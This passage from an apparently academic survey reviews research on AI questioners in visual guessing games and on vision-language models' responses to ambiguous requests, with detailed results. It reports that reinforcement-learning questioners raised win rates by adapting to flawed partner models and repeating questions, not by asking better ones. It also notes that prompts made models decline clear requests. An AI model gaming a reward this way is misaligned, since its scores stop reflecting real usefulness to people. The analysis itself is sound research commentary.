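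People's inconsistency probably explains part of this. Testoni and Fernández found 2,274 opening instructions that mentioned an object without giving its size. In response, 23% of the drawers asked a clarification question, and about 6% asked about size. When the location was missing, 49% asked a clarification question, and about 24% asked about location. Drawers may have been guessing, or expecting the teller to supply the detail later.

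They then let the program ask about size and gave it the correct answer each time. Without questions, it drew 76.9% of objects at the right size. When it asked at the points where human players had asked about size, this rose to only 77.3%, and the overall picture score did not improve significantly. A separate network trained on the timing of human requests brought it to 80.1%. When the program asked whenever its own uncertainty about size passed a low threshold, it reached 87.3%.

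At that threshold, the program asked questions in 97% of games, averaging 3.6 per game in those games. Timing also contributed to its advantage. With the same number of questions, asking when uncertain worked better than asking at random moments, while the network trained on human timing did about as well as random.

The overall picture score improved much less, from 3.31 to 3.40 out of 5. The program was also fairly simple, asked only about size and always received correct answers. Even so, the experiment is a good reason not to train a model to ask when people did. Whether a human drawer asks depends on what that drawer is unsure about, and the program's uncertainty may be about something else. The recordings are probably more useful for teaching a model what people ask about and how they phrase their questions.

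## Guessing games: whether trained questioners ask informative questions

Guessing games show more clearly than recordings of people's questions whether the questions help, because every game ends in a right or wrong guess. Much of the work on training questioners uses *GuessWhat?!*, the 2016 game in which one player asks yes-or-no questions about a photograph to find an object that the other player knows. The questioners trained on it were small neural networks, far less capable than current VLMs, but they are still instructive because some of them learned to win more games without asking better questions.

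### The game and its three parts

Both players see the same photograph, which contains 3 to 20 objects. The answerer knows which object is the target and can reply "yes", "no" or "not applicable". The questioner gets a list of the objects only after deciding to guess.

Crowdworkers found the object in 84.6% of the 155,280 games, and later papers usually give the human rate as 84.4%. This rate understates how well people play because it counts unfinished games, 7% of the total, as failures. People won 91% of the games they finished.

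People asked good but not optimal questions. With 20 objects, a player who halves the remaining candidates with each question needs four or five questions, while one who names the objects one by one may need 19. The number of questions people asked grew with the number of objects at a rate between these two. The game's creators suggest that players without a list may have imagined more objects than there were, that some preferred to go through the objects in turn, and that some asked a last question to confirm an object they had already found.

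A program that plays by itself needs three parts, which the researchers trained separately on the human games. The question generator uses the photograph and the dialogue so far to write the next question word by word. The answerer answers each question using the target's category and position. The guesser uses the finished dialogue and the category and position of every object to pick an object.

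The answerer and the guesser both make many mistakes. The answerer's replies differed from people's on 21.5% of human questions, and it can't tell whether a cup is red because it doesn't receive the picture. The guesser chose the right object after 61.3% of human dialogues, compared with 91% for the people who had asked the questions. A success rate therefore measures the question generator, answerer and guesser together, and a question generator can raise it by asking questions that this particular answerer and guesser handle well.

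### From imitation to rewards

The first question generator learned by supervised training to predict the next word of human questions. With five questions per game, it led to the right object 46.8% of the time, compared with 17.1% for random guessing. Shekhar, Venkatesh and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond task success*, note that the game's creators later corrected the 46.8% figure to 40.8%.

A generator trained in this way learns what people tend to say next, whether or not it helps to find the object. In *End-to-end optimization of goal-driven and visually grounded dialogue systems*, Strub and colleagues therefore trained it further by reinforcement learning. They kept the answerer and guesser fixed and had the three parts play complete games of up to eight questions. The reward was 1 if the guesser picked the right object and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm, REINFORCE, makes word choices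 more likely if they came from games that went better than expected, and less likely if the games went worse. This means a pointless question in a successful game can become more likely along with the useful ones.

Strub and colleagues give their results as percentages of the human rate. Their agent scored 62.0% on new photographs, which means it won about 52% of games. Before reinforcement learning, it won 38% to 45%, depending on how it picked its words. Strub and colleagues later revised their figures upwards, and when Shekhar and colleagues ran the published code, the agent won about 56%.

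Although the reward didn't penalise long dialogues, the agent also learned to stop after 4.1 questions on average, probably because extra questions with unreliable answers made the guesser less accurate. The agent sometimes stopped too early, especially when the picture contained many objects of the same kind, as with the four cups, which is when clarification matters most. Its vocabulary on the test photographs also shrank, from 2,893 different words to 1,194.

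### Winning with repeated questions

Shekhar and colleagues compared this agent with their own, which uses a single network component to track the dialogue for both asking and guessing. They trained theirs first on human games and then by what they call cooperative learning, in which the agent plays new games, its guesser learns from the resulting dialogues, and its question generator regularly returns to training on human questions.

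The table gives results on new photographs, where the programs asked eight questions per game. The human repetition rate comes from *The Interplay of Task Success and Dialogue Quality*.

| Questioner | Games won | Games with a repeated question | Distinct questions as a share of all questions | Questions about location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design, supervised | 40.7% | 93.5% | 1.6% | 47.3% |
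| Original design, reinforcement learning | 56.3% | 96.5% | 1.0% | 74.8% |
| Shared component, supervised | 49.7% | 55.8% | 13.6% | 37.1% |
| Shared component, cooperative learning | 58.4% | 52.2% | 14.2% | 38.5% |
| People | 84.6% | 0.8% | 47.9% | 40.0% |

Reinforcement learning added over 15 percentage points to the success rate, but the agent repeated itself slightly more often than the supervised version. In one game, after establishing that the target was a doughnut near the top of the picture, it asked four more times whether the target was at the top, then guessed wrong. The person who played the same game asked about cereal, frosting and sweets.

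The reinforcement-learning agent gained almost nothing from later questions, winning 56.2% of games with five questions and 56.3% with eight. The agent trained by cooperative learning improved from 53.7% to 58.4%, so its extra questions evidently helped. The comparison may be a little unfair to the reinforcement-learning agent, which had learned to stop after about four questions but here had to ask eight. But the supervised version of the same design also repeated a question in 93.5% of games.

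The agent asked about a narrow range of topics for a different reason, which is that it had adapted to an answerer that can't see colour. Only 0.1% of its questions were about colour, compared with 15.5% of people's, and this is sensible with such an answerer. Strub and colleagues had already noticed that their agent tended to ask questions the answerer was likely to get right. The answerer's limitation is unusual, since a person looking at the picture could easily have answered "Is it the red one?"

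### Language quality and useful questions

In *The Interplay of Task Success and Dialogue Quality*, Testoni and Bernardi tested whether success and dialogue quality are correlated more generally. They combined measures such as vocabulary and repetition into one score for how much a program's dialogues differ from people's, and applied it to programs that play three different games. The rank correlation between this score and success was below 0.15. They describe it as statistically significant, but a correlation that small could not be significant with only the seven programs they list, so they presumably calculated it over individual games or some other larger sample.

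The score measures how closely questions resemble those people ask, not how informative they are, so this doesn't show that good questions are useless. In one game, a person asked whether a sandwich had an orange toothpick in it, while the program asked whether the target was on the right. The program's question was less distinctive, but the guesser could use the answer because it works from positions, and the program won.

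Testoni and Bernardi took a supervised agent that won 52.1% of games and gave its guesser human dialogues instead of its own, which raised its success rate to 60.6%. Most of the improvement remained when they kept the human questions but had the program answer them, as success fell by only 2.5 points. People had asked an average of 5.2 questions per game and the agent asked eight, so the guesser won more often with fewer but better questions. Part of the gain could come from familiarity, since the guesser had been trained on human dialogues.

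They also found that the success rate levelled off early in training, while the dialogues continued to grow more varied and less repetitive. Researchers usually keep the version of a program with the highest success rate, which can mean discarding a later version that asks better questions and wins about as often.

Later systems raised success rates considerably. *Answer-Driven Visual State Estimator for Goal-Oriented Visual Dialogue* (2020) describes a system that won 50.9% of games on new photographs after supervised training and 71.3% after reinforcement learning. The system in *Guessing State Tracking for Visual Dialogue* (2020) reached 83.3% on photographs from the training set with newly chosen targets. The human success rate is 84.4%, but it rises to 91% when only finished games are counted. The system's main innovation was a better guesser, which after supervised training beat earlier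 guessers when paired with either of two existing question generators. The higher success rate is therefore weak evidence of better questions.

One way to reduce repetition is to stop asking questions sooner. In *Jointly Learning to See, Ask, Decide when to Stop, and then GuessWhat*, Shekhar, Testoni and colleagues added a separate component that decides after each answer whether to ask again. The dialogues became shorter and less prone to errors, but the success rate fell slightly.

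### Guessing a hidden photograph

Repetition also appeared in a game that Das and colleagues introduced in 2017, where the target is a whole photograph. The questioner sees only a one-line caption and asks ten open questions, such as what colour the car is. After each answer, it predicts a set of numbers that summarises the contents of the photograph. During reinforcement learning, the questioner and answerer both receive a reward when the prediction gets closer to the photograph's actual numbers.

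Murahari, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Generative Visual Dialog by Answering Diverse Questions*, found that the predictions stopped improving after a few rounds and then got worse. One cause was that the two programs repeated exchanges. On average, only 6.7 of the ten questions in a dialogue were unique. The questioner's internal representation of the conversation hardly changed between rounds, so the questioner kept asking similar questions.

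To solve this, they rewarded the questioner during training for changing this representation from one round to the next. A questioner could earn the reward by alternating between two questions, but the one trained this way did so less often than the ordinary supervised version (about 15% of the time, compared with 22%). The number of different questions rose to 8.2 out of ten. The questioner also became better at identifying the right photograph, and human judges rated its dialogues as more consistent, fluent and detailed.

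It is less clear that the extra variety made the questions useful. Testoni and Bernardi found that the improved questioner repeated at least one question in 81% of its games. A supervised program without the new reward repeated itself less and ranked the correct photograph slightly higher among 2,000. That program's ranking stayed about the same from the first question to the last, probably because the caption already contained most of the information it needed. If a player does as well before the dialogue as after it, the final score is almost no evidence of whether the questions were useful.

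### Choosing questions by information gain

AQM, the method in *Answerer in Questioner's Mind*, avoids most of these problems by calculating what each question would reveal. An object detector first lists the objects in the photograph and gives them equal probabilities. The program then takes 200 questions from human games. For every question and every object, a neural network estimates how likely the answerer would be to say "yes", "no" or "not applicable" if that object were the target. From these estimates the program calculates the information gain of all 200 questions and asks the best one. After t answers, the probability of object c is

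p(c | a₁, …, aₜ) ∝ p(c) × Π p(aⱼ | c, qⱼ)

where p(c) is the starting probability, Π means multiplying over all the questions so far, and ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. Suppose a picture contains two people, a dog and a chair, and the network expects the answer "yes" to "Is it a person?" with probability 0.9 for each person, 0.1 for the dog and 0 for the chair. After a "yes", each person has a probability of 47%, the dog 5% and the chair 0%. Asking the same question again would now separate the candidates very little, so AQM has a built-in reason to move on.

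The best version of AQM won 72.9% of games with five questions and 78.7% with ten. The published baselines were 46.8% for supervised learning and 52.3% for reinforcement learning. These later changed to about 41% and 56%, so AQM's lead over reinforcement learning is smaller than it first seemed.

A comparison within the paper gives better evidence about the questions themselves. The program won 42.5% of games when it picked its five questions at random and 65.7% when it picked them by information gain. Both versions used the same kind of question pool and the same guessing method, so the better choice of questions accounts for the 23-point difference.

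AQM depends on predicting the answerer well. Fitting the network to the answerer's own replies raised success from 66.7% to 72.9%. When the network and the answerer learned from separate halves of the human games, success was only 61.6%, though still higher than the reinforcement-learning agent's rate. Lee and colleagues, who developed AQM, warn that training two programs on each other prepares the questioner to work with people only if the answerer behaves like a person.

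In a simpler task, AQM had to find one image among 10,000, each made up of coloured digits. When it received accurate information about the digits, it almost always found the image within six questions. When the average accuracy of this information fell to 95%, it succeeded only 51% of the time, and at 90%, 39% of the time.

AQM's questions can be odd because they come from games about other pictures. In a baseball scene, after asking whether the target was the umpire, it asked, "Single piece in the bunch?" Shukla and colleagues instead trained a generator to write new questions and rewarded it for informative ones. Their reward combines information gain with a measure of how uneven the objects' probabilities have become. The program calculates both from the guesser's probabilities before and after each answer, and repeated questions get no reward. The generator receives the total reward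 for its questions only if the final guess is correct, so it gets nothing for a question that merely makes the guesser confident about the wrong object.

They also tried adding information gain to the training objective while keeping the simple reward for winning. Both versions beat the earlier systems used for comparison. Their rule against repetition, as written, applies only to identical questions, so a generator could still collect rewards by rewording an earlier question.

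### Counting the questions a request needs

In all these games the questioner has to ask something, because it starts with either no description of the object or only a caption of the photograph. A household robot more often gets a request that may already be clear. Khebour and Krishnaswamy built their shopping episodes to test this case, using SIMMC 2.1, a collection of dialogues between customers and a shopping assistant set in realistic pictures of shops. Its annotations mark which of the customer's references are ambiguous and which objects each could refer to. Chiyah-Garcia and colleagues (2023) had earlier used SIMMC dialogues to test whether models can interpret clarifications that are already in the conversation.

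Khebour and Krishnaswamy measure how many questions an episode needs by using an ideal questioner that knows the referent. It repeatedly asks about the attribute that best divides the remaining candidates until one is left. Of the 2,483 test episodes, 1,701 need no question, 550 need one, 184 need two and 48 need three or more. The last group includes 12 episodes that no available question can resolve.

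The untrained model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, mostly asked at the wrong times. Its average reward was 0.486, compared with 0.584 for always answering immediately. Of its questions, 87.5% ruled out no candidates, many because they were about something the conversation had already settled.

The prompt did not describe the task, which explains some of this, but instructions helped only a little. When the researchers told the model to ask exactly one question and then answer, the reward rose to 0.684, the best result without training. They also tried a version that asked only when a confidence score, calculated from the probabilities the model gave the candidates, was below 0.6. It never asked in clear episodes, where the only candidate always scores 1, but it also failed to ask in 40% of the ambiguous ones.

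They then trained the model to imitate the ideal questioner and used the trained model as the starting point for three kinds of reinforcement learning. GRPO runs the model on each episode four times and compares each attempt's reward with the average of the four. ArCHer trains an additional network, called a critic, to estimate how much reward will follow from asking and from answering at each turn. BACE is their own method. The reinforcement-learning figures are averages over several training runs.

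| Agent | Average reward | Right number of questions and right object, two needed | Right number of questions and right object, three or more needed | Questions that ruled nothing out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0.584 | 0% | 0% | n/a |
| Untrained model | 0.486 | 1.6% | 2.1% | 87.5% |
| Imitation | 0.938 | 85.9% | 47.9% | 1.5% |
| GRPO | 0.926 | 66.0% | 25.0% | 0.2% |
| ArCHer | 0.918 | 62.3% | 20.0% | 2.1% |
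| BACE | 0.940 | 85.3% | 56.2% | 0.5% |

All the trained agents asked informative questions. Each question removed about 1.5 to 1.6 bits of uncertainty on average, compared with 0.13 for the untrained model. This task is much easier than writing a good question about a photograph, because the agent chooses from 11 kinds of question about listed facts. But the result shows that imitation can produce useful questions when the agent imitates an ideal questioner rather than a person.

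The amount of training data mattered mainly for follow-up questions. After only 150 examples, the imitating model could tell almost perfectly whether an episode needed a question. But in a sample of episodes that needed at least two questions, it found the right object only 33% of the time. Training on about 11,000 examples raised this to 71%, and adding 18,600 artificial episodes, all of which needed at least one question, raised it to 88%.

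### Stopping one question early

GRPO and ArCHer made the imitation-trained model slightly worse, mostly because the agents stopped asking questions too soon. In one episode, a customer asks about two jackets and the list contains eight candidates. All the trained agents ask about the brand, which leaves five candidates, and then whether the jacket is on the left or right, which leaves two. The imitation-trained model and BACE ask one more question and answer correctly, while GRPO and ArCHer guess between the two and get it wrong.

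Guessing early is the wrong choice, because the rewards are the same as in the earlier example with two equally likely cups, where the robot should ask. The agents were therefore failing to learn the value of the last question rather than skipping a question that wasn't worth asking.

One of the five GRPO runs also lowered the average. It stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 training episodes and ended with a reward of 0.881, while the other four averaged about 0.937, practically the same as imitation. The figures for 960 separate development episodes imply that one GRPO run never asked about an ambiguous request, but on the test episodes all five runs asked about every ambiguous request. The discrepancy is unexplained, and both sets of results are supposed to come from the same trained models.

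Khebour and Krishnaswamy don't test why the agents stopped early, but the design of GRPO and the training data suggest some possible reasons. GRPO gives every turn in an episode the same credit, so it can't distinguish a useful second question from a redundant one. It also learns nothing when all four attempts earn the same reward. Only about one in ten real training episodes needs more than one question, and the reinforcement-learning methods didn't get the artificial episodes that had helped imitation.

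ArCHer did worse than imitation in all five runs. Shared credit can't explain this, because ArCHer's critic evaluates each turn separately. ArCHer was still improving when training ended, though, so too little training may explain some of the gap.

### Separating the decision from the wording

When one model both decides whether to ask and writes the question, training it to decide better can also change how it writes. BACE avoids this by freezing the imitating model, which writes both a question and an answer at each turn. A smaller component, the chooser, estimates the value of each and sends the one with the higher estimate. Reinforcement learning trains only the chooser.

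A program also tracks the remaining candidates for the chooser. After every reply, it removes the objects that no longer fit and reports how many are left. It also calculates how much uncertainty the proposed question should remove and checks whether the proposed answer names a remaining candidate. To give the chooser a reasonable start, the researchers played out both options at each turn of 150 episodes so that it could learn from the difference in reward.

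All five full training runs ended with almost the same reward, and in each, over 99% of the chooser's decisions followed one rule: ask as long as more than one candidate remains. This rule is close to ideal for the game and simple enough to write by hand, given a program that tracks the candidates. When the researchers computed the chooser's features from a list with no candidates removed, it reversed 218 of its 272 decisions in situations where only one candidate was actually left. Most of BACE's success at stopping on time therefore seems to come from tracking the candidates accurately.

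The comparison with GRPO and ArCHer is less informative than it looks, because those agents had to work out the remaining candidates from the conversation, without a tracking program. An ArCHer agent with the same program might have done just as well. The advantage over imitation is also small. On the 48 episodes that needed three or more questions, the difference between 47.9% and 56.2% is 4 episodes. An agent that always matched the ideal questioner and always chose correctly would score about 0.957 overall, so imitation had left little room for improvement.

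A drawback of separating the two jobs is that the chooser can't improve a bad question. In one episode with 39 candidates, BACE asked whether the object was on the left or right, then whether it was at the top or bottom, then left or right again. It correctly decided to ask each time but still had ten candidates left when it ran out of questions, and it guessed wrong. The imitating model solved the same episode with two questions, about customer reviews and available sizes.

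### What the shopping game makes easy

The game removes most of the difficulties a robot would have in noticing ambiguity. The original dialogues take place in pictures of shops, but the agent gets only text, so it doesn't have to find the jackets in an image. It also can't use their colour, pattern or type, because the dataset's rules withhold these. If a customer asks for "the grey one", a person would just look, but the agent has to ask about something like brand or position.

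The length of the candidate list shows whether a question is necessary, which probably explains why 150 examples were enough to teach the model when to ask. A robot looking at a kitchen counter would have to build the list itself. If it overlooked three of the four cups, it would act without asking under the rule that BACE learned.

The game also leaves out the hardest decisions about whether to ask or act. Every listed candidate is about equally likely and every mistake is equally bad, so asking is worthwhile whenever two or more candidates remain. The agent never has to decide whether a candidate that is 90% likely to be correct is good enough to act on, or whether a mistake would be easy to correct.

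Finally, the scripted customer always gives an exact answer, even when the real customer's intention is unknown. In about half of the ambiguous test episodes, the later dialogue never narrows the reference to one object, so the researchers chose the referent themselves, taking the first of two possibilities or picking at random. The trained agents did nearly as well on these episodes as on the others. This suggests that the researchers' choices did not distort the scores much, but it also means the game tests whether an agent can follow consistent clues to a listed object, which is easier than understanding a customer who is vague or changes her mind.

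## Tests of what vision-language models do with an ambiguous request

A VLM given a photograph has to find the candidate referents itself, without a list. Several research groups have tested existing models by giving them a picture and an ambiguous request and recording the first reply. The models had no special training for the task, and if they asked a question, nobody answered it.

### Asking, listing or picking one

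For the RACQUET dataset, Testoni and colleagues wrote 500 ambiguous questions about everyday photographs, such as "What color is the bus?" when there are three buses. They avoided objects that stood out, and as a guideline they kept the largest candidate at most 50% bigger than the next largest. They sorted the replies into three classes. An *explicit* reply asks which bus is meant or describes several. An *implicit* reply, such as "The bus in the middle is blue", picks one bus but identifies it, so the other person can notice a misunderstanding. A *high-risk* reply, such as "The bus is red", gives no hint that there are other buses.

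GPT-4o gave explicit replies 43.3% of the time, the highest rate among eight models, compared with 91% for people. None of the models asked a question, and the LLaVA models and Qwen-VL-Chat gave high-risk replies over 79% of the time. The human figure is imprecise because it comes from only 25 questions, but caution alone doesn't explain it, since the same people answered clear questions about the photographs directly.

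These models date from 2023 and 2024, but newer ones also rarely ask. Riedler and colleagues gave 300 ambiguous questions to Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Molmo2, and without a special prompt the models almost never asked for clarification. Jang and Kim found that a small version of Qwen2.5-VL asked for clarification on 0.8% of the questions where they considered this the right response. Where they wanted a list instead, it gave one 33% of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also tended to answer too confidently.

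### Which object models pick

When a model describes only one object, it usually picks a prominent one. Testoni and colleagues used an image-segmentation program to identify the object described in each reply from three of the models. The object was the largest candidate or the one closest to the centre in 76–78% of cases, compared with 44–52% for a random choice. A robot that chose this way would tend to bring the cup nearest its camera.

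Prominence may also affect whether a model acknowledges the ambiguity. Testoni and colleagues generated 45 pictures of two people of similar size, equally far from the centre, and asked, "What is the person wearing?" GPT-4o and Molmo explicitly acknowledged the ambiguity in all but one case. On 20 real photographs chosen and cropped to match, GPT-4o always did so and Molmo did so in all but two cases. The wording may explain part of this, because in the main test both models were about twice as likely to acknowledge the ambiguity explicitly when asked about "the person" as when asked about, say, "the woman" or "the kid".

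The generated pictures also serve as a test for social bias. The two people in each picture differ in gender, ethnicity or wheelchair use, and the question includes an adjective that earlier research links to a stereotype. One question is "What is the rational person wearing?" Nothing in the picture shows who is rational, so a careful reply would ask which person is meant or describe both, but GPT-4o described the man. Across the 240 questions, GPT-4o, LLaVA and Molmo mostly described the person who fitted the stereotype, although Molmo's choices were nearly even on gender.

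GPT-4o and Molmo almost always described both people when the question had no adjective, so they had evidently detected both. Adding "rational" or "heroic" was enough for them to treat one person as the referent. Testoni and colleagues didn't ask people these questions, so it is unclear how often a person would do the same.

### Instructions for robots

Yeke and colleagues built their 6,069 robot instructions from 1,250 images in five robotics datasets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed the objects in each image with their colours, materials, states and locations. A rule-based program then searched the lists for situations that called for caution, such as two objects of the same kind and colour, and used each one to fill in one of 171 sentence templates. For a scene with two red bowls, the program could write "pick up the red bowl".

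All six models in the main comparison did badly on the 420 ambiguous references. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked a question or expressed uncertainty on 25 of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 10 and GPT-5.4 on none. A language model sorted GPT-5.4's failures across all categories by type, and the most common type was choosing an arbitrary target, with 964 replies.

The test probably makes the models look worse than they are. The prompt included instructions to describe what they would do "to complete the task" and to be "action-oriented", but no mention of asking for clarification. If Claude listed two bowls where there was only one, the instruction was clear. If two bowls are practically identical, a person may not care which one the robot picks up, in which case asking would be pointless.

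Wu and colleagues found a similar weakness with questions written by people. Their test, AbstainEQA, has 1,636 questions about indoor scenes that an agent should decline to answer and 1,636 clear ones. For example, "What is on the white cabinet?" is ambiguous when the scene has several white cabinets. People declined to answer ambiguous questions like this 88.6% of the time. Qwen2.5-VL did so 10.6% of the time, GPT-5 3.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never.

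The models declined some kinds of question more readily than others. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 86.3% of questions whose answers were unavailable, such as the area of a bedroom, but only 4.4% of those with an ambiguous referent. Yeke and colleagues found a similar gap between missing and ambiguous objects.

### Telling a model that it may ask

A prompt can make models much more cautious. Yeke and colleagues added a paragraph saying that declining was acceptable and listing when to do it, including when an instruction has several plausible referents. On a subset of 1,000 instructions, this raised the share on which the model asked or expressed uncertainty from 15.4% to 88.3% for GPT-5.4 Mini, and from 18.2% to 90.8% for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a model designed for robots. Examples of good replies also raised the share, though for GPT-5.4 Mini, examples alone raised it less than the paragraph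 did, to 76.0%.

These totals are weak evidence about ambiguous referents. If the subset had the same mix of instructions as the full set, only about 70 of its 1,000 instructions had an ambiguous referent. Yeke and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 Mini reached between 50% and 97% in most categories, so the improvement was uneven. A bigger problem is that every instruction in the benchmark calls for caution. A robot that refused to do anything would score 100%, and the test can't detect when a robot asks unnecessary questions.

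Half of AbstainEQA's questions are clear, so it can show how often a model declines a question it should answer. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL two versions of a prompt about when to decline. The table's figures for clear questions are calculated from the recall and precision they report.

| Prompt | Declined when it should | Declined when the question was clear |
|---|---|---|
| No added prompt | 28.6% | 8.6% |
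| Coarse | 75.9% | 57.6% |
| Fine-grained | 61.9% | 41.2% |

The difference between the two columns stays at about 20 percentage points, so the prompts made the model decline more often without making it better at telling when it should. The share of correct replies fell from 63.3% to 45.9% with the coarse prompt and to 50.2% with the fine-grained one. These figures combine all five test categories, so the effect on ambiguous referents alone could differ.

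Other results are somewhat better. When Riedler and colleagues told Qwen3-VL to ask if the referent was unclear, it asked about 44% of the ambiguous questions and, judging by its overall score, about 18% of the clear ones. Without the prompt it hardly ever asked, so it could partly tell the two cases apart but did not act on the difference until prompted. With the prompt, the three models responded appropriately to 55–63% of all questions, compared with 50% for a model that never asked.

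Testoni and colleagues also tried a gentler hint, "Let me know if you need further information to answer the question," which had less effect. With it, GPT-4o and LLaVA gave more explicit replies and Molmo gave fewer, and nearly all the explicit replies were still lists. The hint caused no unnecessary questions or lists on 50 clear questions.

### Reasoning before answering

Step-by-step reasoning doesn't reliably lead models to acknowledge ambiguity. Testoni and colleagues asked three models to explain their reasoning step by step before answering. GPT-4o mentioned more than one possible referent in 69% of its replies, yet no model acknowledged the ambiguity in more than 16.1% of its final answers. In one case, GPT-4o listed three aeroplanes with their tail colours, noted that the question didn't specify which one, chose the middle one as the most prominent and answered "red". The prompt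 may have encouraged this by asking for "the final answer", which suggests that there is only one.

Yeke and colleagues compared four levels of reasoning effort in GPT-5.4 Mini. The model's overall rate of asking or expressing uncertainty fell from 14.2% with no reasoning to 9.8% at the highest level. Most of the decline came from requests involving missing objects and underspecified instructions like "Move that over there". For ambiguous referents, the model asked or expressed uncertainty in 2 of 420 cases with no reasoning and 7 of 420 at the highest level, so reasoning neither caused nor fixed its failure to flag the ambiguity.

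Wu and colleagues compared ordinary and "thinking" versions of Qwen3-VL. At the largest model size, the ordinary version declined 31.3% of the questions it should have declined, while the thinking version declined 21.7%. The thinking version also declined fewer clear questions, about 2% instead of 4.5%, so thinking evidently made this model more willing to answer in general. Madge and colleagues found the opposite in their Minecraft test, where prompting Llama 2 to reason led it to ask more questions, so the effect seems to depend on the model and the task.

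### Failing to see the ambiguity, or answering anyway

Models may pick one object because they fail to identify the others that fit the request, or because they identify them but still tend to give a single answer. The remedies differ, since telling a model to ask more often won't help it find a cup it has missed.

One way to separate the explanations is to ask a model directly whether a request is ambiguous, which removes the pressure to complete the task. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (Ding, Tang and colleagues, 2026) does this with Ambi3D, a set of 22,081 instructions about 703 scanned indoor scenes. Three people labelled each instruction, and the set includes only those on which all three agreed. Many of the clear instructions look ambiguous at first, such as one about "the chair by the window" in a room with several chairs.

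In *Seeing Isn't Resolving*, Cecchinato, García Contreras and colleagues (2026) asked the same question about 480 Japanese instructions paired with pictures from a robot's viewpoint. The table shows how often models called an instruction ambiguous when it fitted several objects of the same kind and when it was clear.

| Test | Model | Several objects fit | Instruction is clear |
|---|---|---|---|
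| Japanese instructions | Qwen3-VL | 32.8% | 5.6% |
| Japanese instructions | Gemma 3 | 39.7% | 14.1% |
| Ambi3D | Qwen3-VL | 27.5% | 21.8% |
| Ambi3D | InternVL3.5 | 21.0% | 5.6% |
| Ambi3D | LLaVA-3D | 59.6% | 45.7% |
| Ambi3D | LLaVA-Video | 90.4% | 79.5% |

LLaVA-Video found most of the ambiguous instructions only because it called nearly every instruction ambiguous. On Ambi3D, Qwen3-VL called instructions ambiguous barely more often when they fitted several objects of the same kind than when they were clear. A tendency to answer rather than ask for clarification can't easily explain this, because "ambiguous" was one of the two permitted answers.

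The Japanese test also included instructions whose wording was ambiguous. Some contained a pronoun, as in "Put it on the table", and others left out the object, which is common in Japanese. Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 recognised 93–100% of these as ambiguous. Qwen3-VL also did better on Ambi3D when the problem was a vague adjective, as in "the nice book", recognising 66.7% of such instructions. A model can detect from the sentence alone that an instruction leaves out the object, but it has to find two mugs in the picture to detect that "the mug" is ambiguous.

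Ding and colleagues also showed that better visual evidence helps. Their system, AmbiVer, searches the video of a room for objects of the kind mentioned and uses the camera positions to work out which sightings are of the same object. It then gives Qwen3-VL a picture of each candidate and an overhead map of the room. With this help, Qwen3-VL recognised 53.6% of the instructions that fitted several objects, up from 27.5%, but false alarms on clear instructions also rose, from 21.8% to 32.3%. The gap between the two rates grew from about 6 points to 21, so at least some of the original failures came from failing to find or count the objects.

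Other results support the second explanation. GPT-4o counted the aeroplanes correctly and then answered about one of them. Riedler and colleagues could predict from Qwen3-VL's internal activations whether a question was ambiguous, with 77% accuracy on one dataset and 94% on another, although the model rarely asked for clarification.

A model can score well on such a prediction without detecting the ambiguity in the picture. Wu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the words of their questions, and it correctly predicted whether an agent should decline 85.9% of the time. A version of Qwen2.5-VL trained on the same task scored 86.5% with the correct images and 85.9% with random ones. Wording is a strong clue in this dataset and may be in others.

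*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) found signs of both problems in GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In its puzzle task, a person describes pieces to a model, which must pick them out from 24 that look alike. The researchers separately asked the model how likely each piece was to be the one the person meant.

Vaguer descriptions raised the models' stated uncertainty from about 1.9 bits to 4.0, close to the maximum of 4.6 for 24 pieces. The models' error rate rose from 0% to 77%. Adding similar-looking pieces raised the error rate from 19% to 50% but barely changed the stated uncertainty, so the models mostly failed to account for confusable objects.

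The models also seldom acted on the uncertainty they reported. In the version with images, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of the turns in which it received an instruction, and GPT-5 on 16.7%. Some of these instructions were unambiguous and didn't need clarification, but the models also placed a piece on most of the turns where they were least certain, and often got it wrong.

Both explanations therefore seem partly right, and which matters more depends on where the ambiguity lies. When the sentence is vague, the main problem is that models detect the uncertainty but carry on anyway, whereas they often fail to detect it when the ambiguity is in the scene, as with four cups on a counter. A useful further test would be to ask a model how many cups match before asking whether the request is ambiguous, since it might count four and still interpret the request as meaning the nearest one.

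GPT-5.5 is the newest model in any of these tests, and most of the tests that directly measured whether a model recognises ambiguity used much smaller models. The results are therefore weak evidence about models released later in 2026.

### What a first reply can't show

A model can decline to act without asking a useful question. Yeke and colleagues counted a robot as declining if it said it would first scan the area for the object, and Testoni and colleagues put questions and lists in the same class. Riedler and colleagues checked whether a reply contained a relevant question, but the language model used for this check received only the text, so the check could not show whether an answer would distinguish the objects in the picture. "Which cup do you mean?" and "What is the cup made of?" might both pass, even if all the cups were ceramic.

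A test that stops at the model's first reply also can't show whether the model would understand the answer to a clarifying question. Cecchinato and colleagues came closer to testing this. They gave Qwen3-VL the conversation that led up to an instruction and had it mark the object the instruction referred to. When the conversation made an ambiguous instruction clear, the share of correct choices rose from 39% to 73%. For instructions that were clear on their own, it was 87.9%, so some of the remaining errors probably came from misusing the conversation rather than from trouble marking objects.

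The benefit was much smaller when the picture contained several objects of the same kind. Accuracy rose from 55.2% to 62.1%, compared with 24.2% to 84.5% when the instruction left out the object. Some of the conversations were deliberately written not to resolve the ambiguity, which limits the possible gain. A model that can't tell two mugs apart in a picture may also struggle to apply an answer about which one is meant.

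Finally, a wrong guess does less harm if the person notices it. Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 people recorded exchanges from the puzzle task. When people couldn't see the board and read only the model's usual message, they accepted 78% of its wrong placements. Adding a precise description of the chosen piece and an expression of doubt reduced this to 36%, while people still accepted 74% of the correct placements. However, the researchers added the doubt only to placements they knew were wrong, which no real model could do. When they used the model's stated uncertainty to decide where to add it, people became more doubtful but made no better decisions.

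## Experiments that train or steer models to ask about images

Models may seldom ask questions partly because of how they are trained. Khebour and Krishnaswamy suggest that when training scores one reply at a time, a question gets no credit for what its answer makes possible. Several groups have therefore tried to teach VLMs to ask about pictures. Making a model ask more often is fairly easy, but getting it to ask only when it should is much harder.

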